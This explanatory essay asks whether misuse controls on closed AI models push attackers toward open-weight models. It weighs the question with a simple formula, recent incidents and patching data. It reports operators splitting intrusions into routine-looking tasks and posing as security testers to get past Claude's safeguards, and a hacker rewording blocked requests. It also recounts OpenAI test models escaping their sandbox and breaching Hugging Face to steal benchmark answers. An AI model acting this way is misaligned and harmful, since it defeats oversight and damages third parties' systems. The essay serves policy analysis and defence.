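# Do controls on closed AI models push automated misuse onto open-weight and self-hosted models?

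## Automated misuse campaigns, open-weight models and developer safety frameworks

An automated misuse campaign is a hacking, fraud or influence operation in which AI agents carry out most of the steps, while people choose the targets and review the results. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as scanning a network or sending an email. Other software executes each action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it.

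These agents run on either closed or open-weight models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, can be used only through services its developer controls. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has parameters (the numbers produced by training) that anyone can download, run and modify. To limit abuse, the developer of a closed model can monitor requests, filter them with classifiers (separate programs that flag prohibited content), check customers' identities and ban accounts. These provider-side controls don't apply to someone running a downloaded model. This raises the concern of displacement, in which a blocked operator moves to another model to pursue the same end.

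### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one automated misuse campaign step by step. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says it was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

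The operators had written software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to separate instances of Claude. A request to test a password or sort a table looks routine on its own. The operators also posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude that the work was defensive testing. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses). They connected these tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to outside software.

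A person named a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code worked. It produced a report, and a person decided whether to attack. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours on this sequence and the person spent two to ten minutes. Once inside, Claude collected credentials and tried them on other systems, with a person authorising access to the sensitive ones. The work of stealing data was divided in the same way. Claude spent two to six hours searching a database, extracting accounts and password hashes and sorting what it found by intelligence value, and a person then spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.

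Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of its requests. At the peak, it made thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person could type them. The estimate measures only labour, and people still made the most important decisions. Claude also reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

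Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them and notified the authorities and affected organisations. The bans cut off the group's access to Claude but left it with its target list, orchestration software and open-source tools. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had already passed its access to some networks on to other teams. It is unknown whether GTG-1002 then used a different model with the same software and tools, because Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude and its report ends with the bans.

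### Four ways to reach a model

GTG-1002 worked through accounts on a closed model. An operator has other options, and they differ in who is in a position to intervene.

| Route | Who can see the requests | Who can refuse them | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account on a closed model | The developer | The developer, through the model's training and through filters | The developer |
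| Stolen or resold account on a closed model | The developer, under another customer's name | The developer, by the same means | The developer, until the operator obtains another account |
| Open-weight model on a company's online service | The hosting company | The hosting company, if it adds filters; otherwise only the model's trained refusals | The hosting company, for its own service |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Nobody but the user | Only the model's trained refusals, which the user can try to remove | Nobody |

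According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cybersecurity work because attackers can use the same skills as defenders to find flaws. Security professionals who pass vetting can apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks. Under some business customers' terms, however, Anthropic retains none of their Claude conversations, which makes it hard to recognise a campaign split into innocent-looking requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a tool, in public beta since November 2026, that flags misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

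A stolen account gets an operator past the identity check but leaves the filters in place. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) examines what people need to use a model once it is available. It lists stolen and leaked API keys (the codes that let a program call a model) among the weaknesses of hosted services. Keys belonging to a vetted security firm would presumably be the most valuable, because fewer filters apply to them.

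An open-weight model's developer and its host can be different companies. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls a service that runs models an "inference provider". Any firm with enough suitable processors can become one and do much of what a closed developer does. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a hosted service can authenticate its users, limit their request rates and block them at any time. But a ban applies only to the host that imposes it, and the same weights may be available elsewhere.

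Self-hosting removes the intermediary. It also lets the user weaken the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. The main obstacle is the cost of hardware. Early in 2025 Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running DeepSeek v3, then among the best open-weight models, took eight Nvidia processors costing about $256,000, before servers and electricity. Through DeepSeek's own online service, the same model cost 27 cents per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $1.10 per million tokens of output. Small models derived from R1, a related DeepSeek model, ran on a personal computer. Hardware and models have changed since, but the trade-off between cost and capability remains. A state-backed espionage group can afford the machines, while a small fraud crew has reason to use someone else's or settle for a weaker model.

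Solaiman and colleagues count rented cloud machines as self-hosting. A narrower definition, in which the user controls the hardware, is more useful for studying displacement. A cloud company that rents out a machine might not read what the renter asks a model, but it has a customer record and can switch the machine off.

"Open-weight" describes how a developer released a model, while "self-hosted" describes where someone runs it, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. Evidence that criminals used an open-weight model does not show that they escaped monitoring, since they may have used a hosted service that could have banned them. Users can run a closed model on their own hardware only if somebody steals or leaks its weights, which is one reason developers promise to guard those weights.

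### Safety frameworks and usage policies

Those promises appear in developer safety frameworks, documents in which a company names in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will adopt when a model has them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, that version paired levels of capability with required protections, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place in time. Such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

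Frameworks work by setting thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can devise and execute a novel attack given only a goal.

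In August 2026, after testing an unreleased model named Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, the upper threshold. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. By September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The framework's wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting it because the company's models are reaching levels that were hypothetical when most of it was drafted.

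All of this concerns harm on a very large scale. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing Anthropic reported about the GTG-1002 campaign comes near that, but Claude's actions in it were fairly close to OpenAI's description of High cyber capability. Both can be true because the High threshold depends on what a model could do in the hands of all its users. Once a model crosses it, the safeguards apply to everyone, so OpenAI's framework also hinders much hacking that is far from catastrophic.

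There is no such side benefit for propaganda and fraud. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it did not meet the criteria for inclusion. The company instead handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse, according to its announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fraud is not among the framework's three tracked areas.

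Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets different thresholds, which cover help with chemical and biological weapons (at two levels of difficulty), AI systems in a position to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, fraud or influence operations. Version 3.4 has been in force since July, and a page Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns.

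A usage policy sets out how a provider's customers may use its models. It has no capability thresholds. Providers enforce it through the kinds of filters, investigations and bans that GTG-1002 encountered, and these can be as strict as anything a framework requires. Anthropic blocks most cyber work on its general models, although its framework has no cyber threshold. It has also delayed releases on similar grounds. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new models until its misuse classifiers improved. The article does not connect the decision to any threshold in the framework.

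Legal requirements have begun to bring some smaller harms into framework documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, has a much lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. It lists influence operations as a risk, under "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI sets no capability tiers for them and argues that monitoring after release may deal with them better than tests beforehand. Fraud has no category of its own here either. A scam that took $1,000 from each of a million people would cause $1 billion in losses, but it would be hard to call that a single incident.

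So a usage policy may shut a fraud crew out of a closed model, and safeguards triggered by a threshold may do the same to a state-backed team. Both can then look for a substitute. Unlike usage policies, the frameworks also contain clauses on how a developer may take other companies' weaker safeguards into account, which bears on displacement.

### The displacement argument

Controls on a closed model affect only the people who use it. A blocked operator can switch to an open-weight model and keep the same targets and tools. If hosting companies ban the operator too, he can run the model on his own hardware. The harm then still happens, but the closed model's developer can no longer observe it.

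How much harm a block prevents depends on two quantities. The switching share, *s*, is the fraction of blocked campaigns that continue on another model. The relative effectiveness, *e*, is the harm such a campaign does there, as a fraction of what it would have done on the blocked model. A share *s* × *e* of the original harm survives, so the block prevents 1 − *s* × *e*. In a hypothetical case where 80 percent of campaigns continue and each does half the damage, the block prevents 60 percent of the harm even though most operators switched models. Nearly all the harm moves to other models only when both quantities are close to 1. Operators presumably start with the model that suits them best, which would keep *e* below 1, but a substitute that never refuses and that nobody can switch off could partly make up for being less capable.

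The size of *s* depends on what blocked operators do. Some may give up, and others may find it easier to get a new account on the same closed model than to switch models. The size of *e* depends largely on the capability gap, which is the number of months before an open-weight model matches a given closed one. The relevant test here is a whole campaign, because a model that can write an exploit may still fail to stay on task over several days of work. The size of *e* also depends on what can restrain an operator once the weights are public, such as a hosting company, the price of hardware or a better-defended target.

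## The view that controls on closed models move misuse instead of preventing it

The people who argue most firmly that *s* and *e* are both high tend to work in computer security, and they made much of their case in June and July 2026. On 12 June the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it feared what hackers could do with them. Four days later the Beijing company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which many programmers rated close to the best closed models on general sale. The restriction seemed pointless to several security writers.

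### Saxe and Risky Business

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe writes that before GLM-5.2's release, attackers could open fake accounts and disguise their requests, but the provider kept logs that would reveal their methods and targets to anyone who later caught them. He compares this to "hiding in a panopticon" and believes the risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months. He argues that GLM-5.2 removed this risk because an attacker could easily fine-tune it to accept every request and run it on eight Nvidia H200 processors in a warehouse. Those who couldn't afford the processors would soon be able to buy access from other criminals, as they already buy malware and stolen passwords. Saxe also expected criminals to use fine-tuned models for fraud, keeping up long confidence tricks with little human supervision.

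By July, Saxe had drawn a policy from this. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026), he writes that attackers are "unlikely to rely heavily on closed models where they'll be monitored" and that open-weight models are "only a few months behind". He adds that an attacker can make an open model more useful than a closed one by stripping out its safety training and fine-tuning it for offence. He opposes withholding cyber capabilities and wants providers to offer their strongest ones widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more processors and can check their own software before releasing it.

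Tom Uren (2026) is blunter in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an essay from the newsletter *Seriously Risky Business* that Lawfare republished. He calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to spend less effort on export bans and compulsory guardrails and more on securing networks.

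Uren's main example comes from OALABS Research, which obtained the working files of a hacker in Addis Ababa. The man used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, though he seems to have had little skill. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren says the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. That may be right, but Uren doesn't report a test. The case also fits badly with Saxe's account, because the man kept using monitored models and apparently felt no need to leave. His success is good evidence that the guardrails failed, but since nobody blocked him, it doesn't show what a blocked operator would do.

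### Four premises

Saxe, Uren and those who agree with them make four claims: blocked operators can switch to another model, that model is good enough for their purposes, nothing restrains its use, and controls on closed models burden honest users. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true.

Switching is easiest for someone whose tools don't depend on a particular model. GTG-1002 connected its tools to Claude through an open standard, so it could probably have switched to another model without rebuilding everything. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within about ten days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, meaning bypass its refusals. But switching may still take time and effort. In the same issue of his newsletter, Uren discusses police action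 against malware services. When a service went down, criminals moved to another, but they had to rework their attacks around the replacement and grew more suspicious of one another. He concludes that the police "simply have to keep mowing". He doesn't explain why account bans couldn't work in the same way. One possible reason is that police can also go after the replacement service, while nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

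How well an open model can replace a closed one depends on the task. The security researcher Bruce Schneier argues in the Wired article *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (2026) that smaller open models can match Mythos and Fable "with more sophisticated prompting". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, once Facebook's head of security, says he thinks Chinese open models are not far behind Fable at analysing software flaws, but that only the Mythos models could turn such an analysis into a fully autonomous attack. Uren also concedes that attackers can't yet hand a whole campaign to an open-weight model, and thinks the main benefit goes to experts who want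 to work faster. These are large concessions about automated misuse, and they imply that *e* is below 1, at least for campaigns that would otherwise have run on the strongest closed models.

The claim that nothing restrains the substitute model is most convincing when attackers host it themselves. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July, the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that required it to build an exploit step by step (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Anyone who hosts the model can try to remove its remaining refusals. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that an attacker could run it "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". He is right about the provider, but a defender can still see what the attacker does on the defender's network.

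The complaint that controls hurt honest users doesn't depend on displacement. A filter that stops a hospital's security team from examining malware does damage even if every criminal it blocks gives up. Stamos and more than 40 other security specialists made this complaint in an open letter against the June restriction, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode, told Wired that the question is whether a restriction meaningfully reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer".

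### How much a block prevents

Multiplying the share of harm prevented, 1 − *s* × *e*, by the number of blocked campaigns, *B*, gives the number of campaigns prevented in effect:

*B* × (1 − *s* × *e*)

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Blocked campaigns (*B*) | Switching share (*s*) | Relative effectiveness (*e*) | Campaigns that continue | Surviving harm, in original campaigns | Prevented in effect |
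|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 24 | 76 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 90 | 135 | −35 |

Uren's "unwinnable battle" implies something like 0.9 for both quantities, and even there the controls prevent the equivalent of 19 campaigns.

The formula treats all blocked campaigns as equally harmful, which could be badly misleading. In a hypothetical case, 90 small crews would each do one unit of harm and ten state-backed teams would each do 90. Only the ten teams can afford their own hardware, and they switch with an *e* of 0.9. Counting campaigns, *s* is just 0.1 and the controls appear to prevent 91 percent of the harm. But 810 of the 990 units remain, so the controls prevent only about 18 percent. The switching share therefore has to be weighted by harm, and the operators best able to switch may well be the most dangerous.

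Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored models raises a different problem, because an attacker who never opens an account is never blocked. If monitoring keeps him away, *B* should still include him, because he works with a weaker model than he would have chosen. The controls prevent a share 1 − *e* of his harm, even though no provider knows he exists. Saxe's own account of the nine months before GLM-5.2 describes controls having roughly this effect.

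### When a block could increase the harm

Controls increase the harm that blocked operators do only if *s* × *e* exceeds 1. Since *s* can't be more than 1, *e* must be greater than 1 by enough to offset the operators who give up. For example, *e* would have to exceed 1.11 if *s* were 0.9, and 1.67 if *s* were 0.6.

A scammer who moves to a cheaper open model might take more money than before. *Z.ai launches GLM-5.2 open model with strong coding performance* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that using GLM-5.2 through an online service costs about one-sixth as much as using GPT-5.5. A scammer who spends his whole budget on model use could then approach six times as many people. If each approach worked a quarter as often, he would take one and a half times as much money. But that price is for a hosted service, and the host could ban him. He could also have chosen the cheaper model from the start, and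 if he didn't, he presumably expected better results from the expensive one. Money is also not always what limits attackers. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that attackers' skill in using AI at scale had not caught up with their desire to do so.

The absence of monitoring could more plausibly raise *e* above 1, but this depends on what the controls replace. If the closed model would otherwise have had no controls, the operator gains less by self-hosting, because the closed model would not have refused or banned him either. He gains more when a provider that already monitors its customers starts refusing them at the outset. In a hypothetical campaign, the provider would have banned the operator after ten days. If the provider instead refuses him on the first day, he moves to his own hardware, works half as fast and continues for 30 days. He does 15 days' worth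 of harm instead of ten, so *e* is 1.5. If 90 of 100 such operators did this and the other ten gave up, the stricter policy would add the equivalent of 35 campaigns.

This is probably the best argument for Saxe's policy of wide access with monitoring. The argument works only if nearly everyone switches and the monitoring catches people quickly. Anthropic spent ten days mapping GTG-1002's campaign and banning its accounts, but the hacker in Addis Ababa ran more than 1,000 sessions.

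The formula leaves out the burden on honest users. If a control slows defenders enough for attackers to do additional harm equal to *D* campaigns, the total effect is *B* × (1 − *s* × *e*) − *D*. A control that prevents the equivalent of 19 campaigns does more harm than good once *D* passes 19. Critics can therefore argue that displacement has left a control's benefit smaller than the harm from slowing defenders, even if the control doesn't backfire on attackers. This is closer to what Saxe and Stamos believe, though neither estimates *D*.

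### The June 2026 access restriction

Critics of controls point out how quickly GLM-5.2 followed the restriction on Anthropic's models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts the interval at one day. Saxe also says the government regulated frontier models just as near-frontier hacking agents became available to everyone.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter restricting access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), anyone outside the United States, and any foreign person inside it, would need a licence to use either model. An official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* instead describes the concern as a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. To be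 sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June.

GLM-5.2 reached Z.ai's coding subscribers on 13 June, according to *GLM-5.2*, a reference page on the model. That explains the one-day interval, but those subscribers used a service that Z.ai controlled. Z.ai released the downloadable weights on 16 June, the release date CAISI gives. Nobody trains a model with about 753 billion parameters in four days, so the restriction can't have caused Z.ai to build it and could at most have influenced the release date.

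The timing shows that a blocked user would soon have had an open-weight alternative, but not that anyone switched to it. A hacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June would have had better substitutes among other closed models. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and CAISI found that both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had stronger cyber capabilities than GLM-5.2, which it ranked alongside a Claude model from February. Stamos's letter listed GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models among those that could reproduce the capability that had alarmed the government.

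The restriction is also a poor test of misuse controls because it applied by nationality, regardless of what people were doing. Before 12 June only a vetted group, most of them defenders, could use Mythos 5, so there can't have been many attackers to displace. The people known to have lost access included foreign employees of American companies and security teams in allied countries. This supports the complaint about honest users much better than the claim about attackers. Chatham House concludes, more mildly than Uren, that tightening restrictions on a valuable technology "will not fully prevent" its spread.

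### The Hugging Face intrusion

A month later, on 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described another case involving GLM-5.2. An autonomous agent had broken into the company, which hosts open models and datasets for other developers, by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, the security team wanted a language model to read a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. The team first tried closed models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

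Opponents of controls took up the story at once. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Sacks, who wrote, "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security." It also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models. He said that these models "let us do that work without asking anyone’s permission", and that attackers were already using agents and obviously didn't respect any guardrails. TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2* repeats a similar point that Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London made to Reuters. He said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage".

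When Forlini's article appeared on 20 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. To measure their maximum capability, it had reduced their refusals and run them without the classifiers it uses for customers. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to confine them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the internal model was mainly responsible for the breach.

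The attack came from closed models whose developer had turned off many of the usual controls, not from a criminal who had lost access to a closed model and switched to an open one. If the attack is evidence about those controls at all, it suggests that they matter. Hugging Face was the user that switched to an open-weight model, after a closed model refused its work during the emergency. The open-weight model did the job, and using it meant that no stolen credentials left the company's own systems. A well-equipped attacker might switch as quickly, but Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running open models, and reading the log of an intrusion is a different task from carrying one out.

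Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at Robert W. Baird, also favoured refining access controls over removing them. Vetting lowers *D* in the formula and need not let any blocked attacker back in. But it helps only defenders who complete it before they need access, and Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack begins.

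## The view that controls on closed models buy time and visibility

Hugging Face's advice to prepare before an attack is close to the main argument for controls. People who make this argument mostly accept that open-weight models will catch up and that blocked operators will then be able to switch to them. But they argue that controls help even if operators don't give up, because defenders can use the months before the switch to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Providers also learn about operators before banning them, and can warn others.

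### Preparation time

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the strongest closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders who can use the strongest closed models before anyone can run an equivalent without safeguards.

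Refusals, vetting and bans make attackers wait for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. Without these controls, anyone could hack with a new closed model on the day of its release, and it wouldn't matter to attackers that open-weight models were months behind. Attackers wait for the full lag only if the controls work, and the hacker in Addis Ababa didn't have to wait at all.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a more general version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She distinguishes policies aimed at whichever models are currently the most advanced from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can keep track of the few companies able to train the most advanced models. But a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to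 reach every year. She imagines a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of the metal.

Toner therefore agrees with Uren that nobody can keep such capabilities from spreading forever, but she doesn't think this makes restrictions useless. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into common security software and plan for recovery from a major attack. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new capabilities private for longer, and that better testing and forecasting can lengthen it by giving defenders earlier warning. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already proposed this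 kind of work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) as a complement to limiting the spread of AI, partly because limits also block beneficial uses.

An earlier paper explains why such a gap opens, and why it might open again with each new capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* spent on training it:

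*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as hardware and algorithms improve. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, which lets developers with smaller budgets reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and can look for flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and his co-authors expect the leaders' advantage to shrink if performance nears a ceiling. They also warn that a better model may not be enough in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

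In their basic model, people can use only the AI systems they train themselves. Downloadable weights shorten the wait for attackers, who need just one well-funded developer to publish a model but must still be able to run it. AISI's figure of four to seven months applies to large models that need expensive processors, while Toner writes that a capability often takes a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop. Defenders may therefore have longer to prepare for a small crew that hosts its own model than for a state-backed group.

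### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose vetted defenders get a new closed model today and an open-weight model matches it after *L* months. A defender needs *P* months to find the flaws in its systems, get fixes and install them. If *P* is less than *L*, the defender finishes before attackers have the capability. If *P* is greater, it stays exposed for *P* − *L* months. Without early access, it would start work at the same time as the attackers and stay exposed for all *P* months. Early access therefore shortens its exposure by *P* or *L* months, whichever is smaller.

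The table applies this to 100 imaginary defenders.

| Months needed to patch (*P*) | Number of defenders | Months exposed without early access | Months exposed if *L* = 10 | Months exposed if *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 18 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 14 |
| **Total across all defenders** | **100** | **650** | **120** | **335** |

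With a ten-month lag, 85 of the 100 finish in time, but with a four-month lag only 45 do. The shorter lag nearly triples total exposure, though it is still about half of what it would be without early access.

Delays in granting access also matter more when the lag is short. If vetting takes two months, the number who finish in time falls from 85 to 70 when *L* is 10, and from 45 to 20 when *L* is 4.

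How much the slowest defenders gain depends on how attackers behave. When *L* is 4, a company that needs 18 months to patch is exposed for 14 months instead of 18. This helps if the risk of a break-in is spread evenly over time, but hardly helps if attackers scan the whole internet as soon as they have a capable model, because they will find the company in the first week either way. Such scanning is realistic, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who already use Claude to scan for unpatched systems and exploit them quickly.

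Real patching times suggest that four months is very tight. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports data from the credit-rating company Moody's showing that the median time to patch a flaw after disclosure was 87 days if attackers were known to be exploiting it and 107 days otherwise. Someone has to write the patch first, which Anthropic says takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw found by its Mythos Preview model. Two weeks plus 107 days is 121 days, or about four months. With a four-month lag, roughly half of these flaws would still be open when attackers got an equivalent model, even if all of them had been found and reported on the first day.

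This is only a rough estimate. Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years, and companies may patch faster now, but Anthropic's average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had yet patched. Toner also points out that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would shrink *L*.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to put this argument into practice in April 2026. It believed its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical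 software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models similar to Mythos Preview within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. AISI's estimate of the lag doesn't show whether this prediction was right, because the open-weight models it tested had matched only closed models from before Mythos Preview.

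One of the model's first discoveries was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic's progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic based that number on a survey of some of the partners, and it includes all the flaws they found, whether or not they were fixed.

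There is more public evidence about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Outside security firms check some of the model's findings, and Anthropic sends others directly to each project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records what it showed in May.

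| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 reports made by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. That is longer than the shortest lag AISI measured. Some of the 967 were probably not real flaws, because Anthropic had sent most of the early reports without an outside check. Maintainers also sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. Still, patching is slow, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

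In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity is harsher, counting only 217 fixes and calling the result "a staggering failure". His number comes from entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's total for the same date is nearly three times as high. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, makes the more important point that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, neither count includes it.

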